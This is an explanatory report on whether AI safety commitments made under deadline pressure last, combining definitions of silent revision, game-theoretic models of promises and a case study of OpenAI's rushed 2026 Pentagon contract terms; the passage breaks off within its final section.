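# Can AI safety commitments made under deadline pressure be trusted to last?

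## What it means for a safety commitment to last

A safety commitment is a public statement by a company or government that it will or will not do something to limit harm from AI. Since 2023, the large AI developers have made many commitments about how they test their models and protect them from theft, and when they would hold one back from release. Most are voluntary, so the developers are fairly free to rewrite or drop them. Many were also made under deadlines set by a summit, a contract ultimatum, a scandal, or a product launch.

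One such promise is about to reach its first deadlines. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The signers agreed to internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The accord included no dates, but a meeting on 3 December set some, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum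 internal standards for those controls in place.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Some parts of the accord are still easy to forecast. Six very rich companies can hire an auditor in four weeks if they want to. It is much harder to guess whether an auditor's findings will ever delay a release, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A person can therefore be confident about whether one part of the accord will last and have no idea about another.

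### Kinds of commitment

Usage terms are the rules a company sets, in a policy or a contract, for what customers may do with its AI. A policy might forbid every customer to write malware with the model. A clause in a contract with one police force might rule out using it to identify people in crowds. The difference matters for how long the rule lives: a company can usually edit its own policy overnight, while a change to a contract normally needs the other side's consent. (That is less protection than it sounds when the other side is the one asking for the change.)

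A safety framework is a company's published document on how it will test models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation group METR. Some frameworks contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if adequate safeguards are not ready. Meta, for example, promises to stop developing a model that reaches its "critical" risk threshold if the company cannot mitigate the risk. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

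Other commitments are pledges to governments, such as the September accord. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France.

The definition specifies "public" because outsiders cannot tell whether a promise they have never read is still in force. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others had reviewed a voluntary framework for evaluating models, which the White House would not release. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules".

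### Text, conduct and effect

People who say that a commitment "stuck" may mean that its text is still in force, that the company's conduct matches it, or that it still has the effect its makers intended. Durability is how long the substance of a commitment stays in force, whether or not anybody obeys it. Compliance is whether conduct matches the commitment while it is in force. A company can comply fully with a commitment and still remove it later.

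The intended effect is the easiest of these to lose without anyone noticing. Suppose a company called Larkfield makes this promise after an embarrassing leak: "We will arrange appropriate external testing of our most powerful models before release." In the first year, an outside laboratory gets six weeks with the new model and full access to it. The testers find a serious flaw, and Larkfield delays the launch by a month to fix it. In the third year, a contractor gets two days, through the same interface that customers use, after Larkfield has set the launch date and bought the advertising. The contractor's report arrives just before release and changes nothing.

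The wording of the commitment on Larkfield's website has not changed, so the commitment is fully durable. Whether Larkfield has complied with it is arguable, but the company's lawyers would win the argument, because two days of testing is external testing and the company decides what is "appropriate". But the commitment no longer serves its purpose, which was to give an outsider a real chance of finding a flaw in time to matter.

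If Larkfield had promised six weeks of full access, it would have had to break or rewrite the promise, and either would have been visible. Vague commitments therefore tend to do better in any count of surviving texts, because they contain less that a company could need to remove. A researcher who finds that some class of pledges lasts well has to check how much those pledges required. The accord's clause on auditors has partly the same problem. Anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but the quality of the audit is harder to check.

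### How commitments end

A commitment ends most cleanly through open revision, where the company publishes a new text and tells readers what it changed. A blunter ending is reversal, where the company withdraws the promise or announces that it will now do what it had promised not to do. Both leave a public record, which makes them easy to count, so they probably get more attention in discussions of broken pledges than they should.

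Silent removal takes more work to find. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of the developers' safety frameworks and supplies the most exact definitions available. A material change is an edit that alters a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. Suppose a framework contains the sentence "Before every release, an outside laboratory will test the model for biological and cyber risks; we will publish the results and delay the release if the model fails." An editor could weaken it in each of those respects:

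- scope: drop "and cyber"
- threshold: turn "every release" into "every major release"
- responsible party: replace the outside laboratory with an internal team
- strength: write "may" for "will"
- disclosure: send the results to the board instead of publishing them
- consequence: "review" the release instead of delaying it

Zhu treats a list that begins with "including" as part of the company's promise, so dropping an item from it is a material change, but treats a list that begins with "for example" only as illustration.

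A silent change is a material change that the company's own account of the revision does not identify. Zhu's test is whether a reader who had only the company's changelog or announcement would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Sometimes there is no new version to compare. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with altered text at the same web address or under the same version label. A commitment missing from the new framework may also simply have moved to a companion document, and Zhu codes such cases as relocated, not removed. However, the same code covers commitments that survive only in a section of non-binding recommendations, even though moving a commitment there changes the company's obligations.

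A company can also miss a due date without editing or withdrawing its commitment. Whether anyone can call this a failure depends on how the commitment is worded. The December statement on the accord commits the companies to having internal standards in place by 31 January. For the board review, however, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they only "will aim" to hold a meeting by that day. A company that holds no meeting by then could still say that it aimed to.

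A company can weaken a commitment by reinterpreting it, without changing its wording. The commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 could be reinterpreted this way. Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* reproduces their text. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the clause covers every leading model of 2026. If it means the frontier on the day of each release, the clause exempts a new model that is slightly less powerful than the best rival's. The first reading seems more natural, given the examples, but a company could adopt the second without changing the text.

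Some commitments end as their makers planned. The 2023 signatories intended theirs to hold until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. A pledge replaced by an equivalent law has achieved its purpose and should not be counted as broken.

The same goes for a company that replaces a bad rule with a better one. Suppose a framework commits a company to a particular test of hacking ability, and two years later every new model gets full marks on it. The test no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones, so continuing to run it would keep the commitment but provide no protection. Switching to a harder test would change the commitment's text to preserve its effect. METR found provisions for updating in all twelve frameworks. The Seoul signatories also reserved the freedom to update their approaches, which "may evolve in the future", but undertook to explain any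 changes publicly, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

A company that wants to get rid of an expensive rule can also say that the science has moved on, so the stated reason is weak evidence either way. A better check is whether the new rule would still stop the company from doing what the old one would have stopped. Zhu counts an edit as a weakening if it weakens a commitment in one respect, even if it strengthens it in another. This may be harsh on some honest revisions, but it prevents a company from using an unrelated improvement to hide a weakening.

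### Hurry, pressure and the test

A hurried pledge is one whose makers settled the text in days or a few weeks because of an outside deadline or crisis. A deliberated pledge is one whose makers drafted it over months, with internal review or outside consultation and no deadline forcing its release. Many commitments fit neither definition. The Seoul signatories, for example, had months to produce their frameworks, from May 2024 until the Paris summit in February 2025, but they also had a fixed deadline. Anyone who sorts pledges into these two groups has to assign such cases to one of them, and the choice could change the result.

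Haste and pressure can damage a safety commitment in different ways. Haste leads to loose definitions, forgotten exceptions and engineers who first hear of the commitment on the news. Pressure, which comes from what the company stands to lose, can lead it to promise something it never wanted to do, and extra months of drafting would not necessarily fix that. Pressure can cause haste, but each can occur without the other. A company may spend a year writing a careful policy under heavy pressure, or write one hastily the night before a launch when nobody is pressing it.

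The timing of the pressure also matters. The accord followed what Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called the "most alarming run" of AI safety failures so far, and that sort of pressure pushes companies to sign. The pressure that tests a commitment usually pushes them the other way, and it comes when keeping the promise would hurt the business. For example, an auditor might report a week before a flagship launch that the controls don't work, or a large customer might want a restriction removed. A pledge may or may not face that kind of pressure, whether it was written calmly or in a panic.

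The natural measure of durability is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a commitment still in force is weakened or dropped. With a steady hazard of 20 per cent a year, the chance that a commitment survives three years intact is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. But the hazard is unlikely to be steady. It should be low while the commitment is easy to keep and jump when a launch or a contract makes it hard to keep. If that first happens in the third year, the commitment's survival through the first two is poor evidence that it will last.

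### Prediction and causation

A forecaster needs to know whether rushed commitments are reversed more often than others. Forecasters usually start with a base rate, the share of comparable past commitments that were kept, and they need to decide whether to use a lower one for rushed commitments. A regulator who can make companies take longer, for instance by requiring a consultation period, needs to know whether rushing causes the reversals. If it doesn't, the delay won't make commitments more likely to last.

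Invented numbers show how far apart the answers can be. Suppose companies make 100 hurried and 100 deliberated pledges, and within two years weaken 42 of the hurried ones and 18 of the others. Suppose also that they weaken half of the contested pledges, meaning those that conflict with something a powerful customer or investor wants, and a tenth of the rest, regardless of how long anyone spent drafting them. If 80 of the hurried pledges are contested, companies weaken 40 of those and 2 of the other 20, which makes 42. If 20 of the deliberated pledges are contested, companies weaken 10 of those and 8 of the other 80, which makes 18.

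In that world, the forecaster is right to trust a hurried pledge less, at least when nothing else is known about it. Once the forecaster learns that a pledge is contested, knowing the drafting time doesn't improve the forecast. If a regulator imposed three months of consultation on all the hurried pledges, 42 of them would still be weakened. In another world, where rushed drafting produces unworkable rules that companies later have to abandon, the totals could be the same, 42 and 18, but the consultation would keep many pledges from being weakened. To tell the two worlds apart, researchers would need to compare hurried and deliberated pledges that faced similar opposition, or find an event that changed the drafting time and nothing else.

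### The main public commitments, 2023 to 2026

- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make voluntary commitments to the White House. The date is that in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability make matching commitments, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).
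- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies, by the UK government's count, sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit.
- 7 February 2025: Officials add further companies to the list of signatories in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
- December 2025: METR counts twelve companies with published safety frameworks.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
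- 3 December 2026: The signatories and the White House set the accord's first due dates, 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027.

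## What theory predicts about promises made in a hurry

Economists and political scientists developed most of the theory of promises while studying house sales, patents, inflation and war. Little of it is about hurry, but it explains why people break promises they meant when they made them. We can use those explanations to work out where a deadline would make a broken promise more likely.

### The commitment problem

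A company that promises to hold back a dangerous model usually wants something in return, such as legislators dropping a bill. Once they drop it and the session ends, the company has what it wanted, and only the burden of keeping the promise remains. This is the commitment problem, in which the promise that is best to make today may be best to break later, even if nothing unexpected happens in between.

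Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the problem its standard form. One of their examples is patents. A government wants inventors to expect patent protection, because otherwise they won't invent much. Once an invention exists, though, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it.

In their two-period version, a government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, people respond with decisions x₁ and x₂, and social welfare S depends on all four. People choose x₁ before they see π₂, but with an eye to what they expect it to be. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ takes x₁ as fixed, and settles where

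∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

A government that chose the whole plan at the start would add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

If the policy people expect in the second period, π₂, affects what they do in the first, x₁, the plan that was best at the start stops being best halfway through. In the AI case, π₂ is whether the company really holds back the model, and x₁ is whether the legislators drop the bill.

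The policymaker in this model considers the whole future at every step. The problem arises only because, by the second period, nobody can influence a first-period decision any more. Replacing a company's impatient managers with patient ones would therefore not be enough. The problem also hurts the party making the promise. Legislators who expect the company to go back on its word will pass the bill anyway, so even a company that sincerely wants to trade restraint for freedom from regulation can't do so.

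In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) looks for ways out of binding commitments. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party to pay no more than $16,000 or forfeit $5,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, so the buyer gains by giving up the freedom to pay more, because the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. However, the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet.

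Contracts have a similar weakness. Schelling points out that a corporation's "right" to be sued is useful to it, because nobody would lend to a company they couldn't take to court. But the party who can sue can choose not to, and the people a clause protects, such as a crowd that a police force wants to scan, usually have no say in that decision.

### Cheap talk

Most safety pledges are free to announce. Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, it doesn't bind the sender, and the listener can't verify it. Cheap talk can still be honest. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) propose two tests for a statement of intent. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants listeners to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once listeners believe it. If two colleagues want to eat together and one says which restaurant she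 is going to, her statement passes both tests.

A pledge to delay each release until an outside laboratory has tested the model fails both. A company that planned to skip the tests would also like the public to believe the pledge, and once the public does believe it, the company has, if anything, less reason to pay for them. Some AI pledges are more like the restaurant. If several companies promise to report incidents in a common format, each may gain from using the format that the others use, and the promise could last for years with no penalty behind it. (Farrell and Rabin also observe that people seem to lie less than game theory implies they should, which is some comfort.)

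When a speaker's and listener's interests only partly agree, the speaker can still convey information by being vague. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a speaker who knows some quantity and a listener who must act on the speaker's report. In equilibrium, the speaker reports only which of several ranges the quantity falls in.

Suppose that companies' safeguards range evenly from 0 to 100 in quality, and each company wants the public to think its own are 10 points better than they are. It doesn't want to exaggerate more than that, because customers would then rely on protection it can't provide. Companies can't credibly report exact scores, because they would add 10, the public would subtract 10, and companies would start adding 20. But they can credibly use two labels. Companies below 30 say "basic" and the rest say "strong", which the public takes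 to mean 15 and 65, the averages of the two groups. A company at 20 wants to pass for 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it says "basic". With this much conflict of interest, more than two labels wouldn't be credible, and if companies wanted to exaggerate by 25 points, even two wouldn't be.

Vague wording is poor evidence of haste. A company may spend a year on a pledge and still keep it vague, because outsiders would have no reason to believe a more precise one.

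### Tying hands and sinking costs

To convince people who don't take its word, a company has to do something that an insincere company would be unwilling to do. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a political leader to do this in a crisis. A leader can tie hands by setting up a penalty, such as the anger of voters, that follows only if the leader later backs down. Or a leader can sink costs by spending money now, such as on mobilising troops, that is gone whatever happens afterwards. Only tying hands alters the later decision, because it makes breaking the promise worse for the leader. Sunk costs just let observers infer something about a leader who was willing to pay them.

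In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by sinking costs or by tying their hands. If AI pledges worked like that, it would hardly matter how fast anyone wrote them, as long as they were costly enough. Fearon found it puzzling that this logic fails in some real cases. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) argued that mobilisation sinks costs and ties hands at the same time, and showed that bluffing is then possible.

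A company that writes its announcement in a week can't have spent much on it beforehand. It can promise to spend money later, but Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, classes such costs separately as installment costs, and notes that a government that announces a military base has not yet paid for it. A company that promises $1 billion for safety research over five years can likewise stop after the first year. Months of preparation tend to involve spending on staff and on building the tests the company will need. That spending also makes the pledge easier to keep, because the company already has the tests.

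A company can tie its hands quickly by making a promise in public, where breaking it could damage its reputation. A chief executive who makes a promise on television next to a president has an enormous audience within minutes. But Schelling argued that a reputation can secure a promise only if outsiders can see both the promise and the result. In 1950, for example, the American agency running the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not yet set the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had raised or cut any country's aid, and the announcement was not very plausible. Hurried AI pledges can have the same problem, because writing terms that outsiders could check takes longer than finding an audience.

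An escrow deposit is one strong signal that a company could send quickly. It belongs to Quek's remaining category, reducible costs, which the sender pays at once and can recover later by keeping its word. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this to a promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They suggest that the United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke the promise. They call this relatively unprecedented between states, but a company that wanted people to believe a hurried pledge could pay into an escrow account within days.

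### What drafting time buys

*Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) starts from the premise that parties to a contract can rarely specify everything that might happen. *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2002) attributes these gaps to the cost of describing circumstances and behaviour, and divides them into discretion and rigidity. A contract leaves discretion when it doesn't describe in enough detail what a party must do, and it is rigid when the duties don't vary enough with circumstances. "We will carry out appropriate testing" leaves the company discretion. "We will release nothing without 90 days of outside testing" is rigid, because it would also delay an urgent security fix.

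In *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship*, Battigalli and Maggi (2008) later modelled the cost of writing a contract as rising in proportion to its detail. Writing down the terms is probably the smallest difficulty in making a hurried pledge. Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, concentrates on the effort of thinking. Anybody can foresee that the price of oil may rise, but somebody drafting a contract still has to think of it and link the contract price to it. Tirole measures a contract's incompleteness by the probability that the parties will have to change its design later.

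Suppose the standard wording of a pledge would turn out to be wrong for 40 out of 100 companies. If three months of review catches the fault in 30 of those cases, the other 10 pledges will need changing later. If a weekend of drafting catches it in only five cases, 35 pledges will need changing later.

How a company handles a flawed safety rule depends on the flaw. If a rigid rule blocks something harmless, it will soon annoy people inside the company, who will rewrite or ignore it. A vague rule annoys nobody, so it stays on the website while the company does as it likes. Haste should produce more rules of both kinds. Their effects on survival could cancel out, so a researcher who counts only surviving texts could find no difference between hurried and deliberated pledges.

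Contract theory also assumes that each party has someone to negotiate with. Hart and Moore studied contracts with a built-in procedure for revision, and found that the parties' freedom to abandon the contract and negotiate a new one severely limits what such a procedure can do. A company that has made a pledge to the public can change it without negotiating, by publishing a new version.

Extra time can also be used to weaken a pledge. In Tirole's model, parties tend to look for the problems that would hurt themselves, and may put more effort into the search than it is worth to the two of them together. A company's lawyers who have three months to review a pledge will find the sentences that could hurt the company. Some deliberated pledges may last because their drafters made sure they would never constrain the company.

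### A model of keeping and reneging

A simple model shows how a deadline can matter even if drafting time makes no difference. A company gains B from making a pledge. When the pledge binds, the company loses c if it keeps the pledge, or r in trust, customers or fines if it breaks it. By then it already has B, so B doesn't affect the decision, and the company keeps the pledge if c is at most r.

Before signing, the company doesn't know exactly what c will be. But it knows that it will later keep or break the promise, whichever loses it less, so it expects to lose the smaller of c and r. It signs if B is greater than that expected loss.

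Take 100 companies and a penalty of $40 million. (All the numbers are invented.) The cost of keeping the pledge will turn out to be either $10 million or $100 million. Fifty careful companies already do most of what the pledge asks, and each has a 90 per cent chance of the low cost. The other fifty are in a rush to release their models and have only a 20 per cent chance of it. The expected losses, in millions of dollars, are:

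- careful company: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13
- rushing company: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 40 = 34

A pledge might normally bring a company $20 million in goodwill. As a summit approaches, the host wants signatures and staying away would look terrible, so for a few weeks signing might be worth $50 million.

| | Ordinary month | Before the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from pledging (B) | $20 million | $50 million |
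| Companies that sign | 50 | 100 |
| Pledges they keep | 45 | 55 |
| Share kept | 90% | 55% |

The careful companies behave the same way in both columns. The share of pledges kept falls because the summit brings in fifty companies that expect a high cost, and they keep only 10 of their 50 pledges. After the summit, B drops back to $20 million. The rushing companies would never have signed at that level, but by then they had already signed.

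The number of pledges kept rises from 45 to 55. A government that wants as much careful behaviour as possible may therefore be right to hold the summit, even though a forecaster should trust each signature less.

Now suppose that hurried drafting has a separate effect, making the $100 million outcome ten percentage points more likely for every company because the text covers things nobody meant it to cover. The careful companies now keep 40 pledges and the rushing ones 5, so the share kept falls again, to 45 per cent. Of the total fall of 45 points, 35 come from which companies signed and 10 from hurried drafting. A consultation period that left the pressure as strong as before would recover only the 10 points.

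The penalty matters more than either. If it is $110 million, no company would break the pledge, and the expected loss from signing becomes $19 million for a careful company and $82 million for a rushing one. Only the careful companies sign before the summit, and they keep all 50 pledges. This matches Fearon's model, in which nobody bluffs. If instead the wording is so loose that outsiders can't prove a breach, and the penalty is only $5 million, all 100 companies sign, even in an ordinary month, and none of them does what the pledge was meant to make it do.

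### Predictions that evidence can test

If this is roughly right, companies will probably revise hurried pledges sooner than deliberated ones. The timing and direction of the revisions would help to show why. If the cause is bad drafting, changes should come when staff first try to apply the text, and some should make it stricter, since people who write in a hurry leave out requirements as well as exceptions. If the cause is that reluctant companies signed, changes should come when keeping the pledge gets expensive, and nearly all should weaken it.

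Vague pledges should survive however long anybody spent on them, so a fair comparison of hurried and deliberated pledges has to hold vagueness constant.

A pledge should also last about as long as the pressure behind it. In the month after a scandal, with journalists asking questions every day, breaking a promise might cost a company $120 million, so it would keep a promise that costs $100 million to honor. Two years later, the journalists have moved on and the penalty is back to $40 million, so the company drops the promise, even though its text and the cost of honoring it haven't changed. The hazard rate, meaning the chance that a surviving pledge is broken in a given period, should therefore depend more on outside events, such as the election of a less interested government, than on the pledge's age.

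Patell and Guest describe two further reasons for promises to decay, and both apply to companies as well as states. The first is the power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a promiser that has become far more powerful. If a company's sales grow tenfold, a month's delay that used to cost $10 million costs $100 million, and a penalty of $40 million no longer deters it. The second is the type shift problem, in which the people in charge change, or change their minds. Neither problem depends on hurry, so deliberated pledges should weaken for these reasons too, and comparing a three-year-old hurried pledge with a deliberated one from last spring would be unfair.

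Schelling's remedy for fading pressure was to divide a promise into small steps, so that neither side ever has much to gain by cheating on the next one. The due dates in the White House accord partly do this, but the first steps require too little of the companies to show what they would do if a step meant giving up a product launch.

### When a quick signature is good news

There is an argument for the opposite prediction, that hurried pledges are more reliable than deliberated ones. Tirole cites work by the economist Kathryn Spier on why people leave known dangers out of contracts. Somebody who asks for an exception reveals that they expect to need it. For example, a bridegroom who wants a detailed clause on infidelity gives the bride reason to think he expects to be unfaithful. By the same reasoning, a company that signs a plain text on the first day, before its lawyers have added any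 exceptions, may be revealing that it doesn't expect to need them.

Suppose in the model that, before the summit, each company can choose between the plain pledge, worth $50 million, and a hedged one that is worth $25 million and never costs anything. A careful company expects to make 50 − 13 = $37 million from the plain pledge, so it chooses that one. A rushing company expects only 50 − 34 = $16 million from it, so it chooses the hedged one. Their choices reveal which type they are. But if the host allows no time for a hedged version, a company that doesn't sign the plain pledge gets nothing. Both types then sign, and their signatures no longer distinguish them.

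A quick, plain signature is good news mainly when the company turned down a softer option. Signing today gives some evidence about a company if it could respectably have waited three months for a review, but not if it signed because the cameras were already in the room. Even in the better case, the signature shows only how burdensome the company expects the commitment to be, and after two days of thought that expectation may be badly wrong. Spier's point also weakens the signal somewhat, because companies that do expect to need an exception have a reason to keep quiet about it.

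### Leaving room to adapt

Nobody in 2026 knows what the right safety test will be in 2029, so a pledge that fixed every detail would soon be wrong, even after months of drafting. Waiting also has a downside. Tirole describes a model by Bolton and Faure-Grimaud in which planning ahead lets people react faster to later events but delays their first decision. If models are already dangerous, a rough pledge this month may do more good than a polished one next year.

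In *More is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart argue that parties sometimes leave out contingencies they could easily have described. A clause about one event leaves less to argue about if that event occurs, but it also gives the parties a reference point that can hinder agreement when something else happens. For example, if a framework promises a 60-day delay for biological risks, everyone arguing about a new cyber risk will start from 60 days, whether or not that number suits it.

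Schelling warned, however, that visible loopholes make a commitment less credible. He was writing about threats, but there is no obvious reason promises would be different. The keep-or-renege model suggests how to weigh the two. Suppose a clause lets a company replace an obsolete $100 million test with an equally good one that costs $30 million. If the penalty for breaking the pledge is $40 million, the company would break a rigid pledge but keep the flexible one. Now suppose the clause also lets the company decide what counts as equally good. Outsiders can no longer prove a breach, so the penalty falls to $5 million and the company runs neither test.

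## Case reports: usage terms and contracts settled in days

In the last week of February 2026, the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on military use of its models. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI announced a deal with the same department, and three days later it announced stricter terms. The two rivals had to decide what to promise the same customer on the same subjects in the same week, so their choices are easier to compare than most in news about AI companies. The comparison is still rough because the department was threatening only Anthropic.

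### The ultimatum

In July 2025, the Pentagon (which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War) signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each contract paid up to $200 million for AI prototypes for the armed forces, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet sued to obtain. Anthropic's terms ruled out using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

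In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept such a term by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The February dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion.

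The Pentagon needed Anthropic's consent, so it tried to pressure the company into agreeing. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, listed three threats: the Pentagon would remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, to make Anthropic remove the limits. Amodei pointed out that the last two contradict each other, since the label implies that Claude is a danger and using the Act implies that it is essential.

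### OpenAI's first wording

Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced his company's deal on Friday 27 February, hours after publicly backing Anthropic's stand. The government had dropped Anthropic earlier that day.

The drafting took longer than those few hours. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document, signed on 6 February, in which OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of its 2025 contract. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that the Pentagon and OpenAI began working on an alternative as the talks with Anthropic went badly. So the two sides probably had between a few days and three weeks to settle the limits on use. The pledge was still hurried, and Altman called the deal "definitely rushed".

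The reason for OpenAI's timing is less obvious. The ultimatum applied to Anthropic, so OpenAI could have waited. Altman said OpenAI wanted to calm the dispute and "avoid a much worse outcome". OpenAI also stood to gain from replacing a rival, as critics pointed out.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted the next day, announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also included some of the contract's wording, which was much narrower than the red lines.

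The red line on autonomous weapons is a flat ban, but the contract stops the Pentagon from letting the model independently direct them only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. The clause therefore mostly repeats restrictions the Pentagon already places on itself. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* notes that the policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is not the same as requiring a person to approve each strike.

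OpenAI says the Pentagon couldn't loosen the clause by changing its policy, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The published text gives a date for one Pentagon directive, on testing autonomous systems, but the words that set the limit on weapons, "law, regulation, or Department policy", have no date. On the published words alone, the Pentagon's lawyers would have a good argument that later changes count, though OpenAI may have a good argument against this from the rest of the contract.

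OpenAI put more weight on how it would deliver the model. It would run the model only in the cloud, with its own safety software and security-cleared OpenAI engineers involved. It argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a copy of the model on the weapon itself. That seems right for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less so for one that is still connected, because a model in a data centre could pick the targets and send them to the drone.

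### The amendment, clause by clause

The complaints began at once. Altman spent part of the weekend answering questions on X, many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store, according to Nolan (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. Altman then approached Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the deal for the Pentagon, to rework the contract.

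On Monday 2 March, OpenAI published additional language. Altman told staff that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". (Read closely, that is mostly regret about the announcement. He went on to talk about the need for clear communication.)

| Subject | Wording of 28 February | Additions of 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "all lawful purposes" | No change |
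| Watching Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | Not to be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" |
| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | Ban on deliberate tracking covers "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
| Laws named on surveillance | Fourth Amendment, two surveillance and security statutes, Executive Order 12333, Pentagon directives | Fourth Amendment and the same two statutes |
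| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | No exclusion | Pentagon "affirmed" that they won't use the service without a new agreement |
| Domestic policing | Only as the Posse Comitatus Act and other law allow | No change |
| Autonomous weapons | Barred where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |
| High-stakes decisions | Barred where the same rules require human approval | No change |

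The biggest gain is in the third row. American agencies can buy people's location records and browsing histories from data brokers without a warrant. Under the first wording, the Pentagon could have argued that data anyone can buy isn't "private information", and that a surveillance programme with any internal rule isn't "unconstrained". The new wording closes the first loophole and avoids the second.

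It also opens a new one, because "intentionally" and "deliberate" are familiar words in this field. Suppose an agency collects a foreign company's messages, including those from ten thousand Americans who wrote to the company. The government has long called collecting the Americans' messages "incidental" and claimed the right to do it. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) quotes a former Pentagon official who called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card". The digital rights group EFF called such terms "weasel words".

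Still, OpenAI described the March text as an addition. If the February clauses remain in the contract, it forbids everything it did before and more, so the change probably wouldn't count as a weakening even under Zhu's strict test. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the change "a significant improvement" on surveillance but said it did nothing about autonomous weapons, which seems a fair summary.

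The clause on intelligence agencies is harder to assess. OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed it but did not include it in the language it quoted. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, told The Intercept that he didn't believe the clause was in the contract. Its scope is also unclear. Poulson found that OpenAI already had a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, a military command whose head has also run the NSA. Cyber Command isn't itself an intelligence agency, so OpenAI's statement could be accurate and still mislead readers.

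### Was it haste or pressure?

The amendment came within three days and made the terms stricter, which fits the explanation that the original was badly drafted. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, said that over the weekend "it became clear" that the original language left legitimate questions unanswered. That sounds like people finding a gap they had missed.

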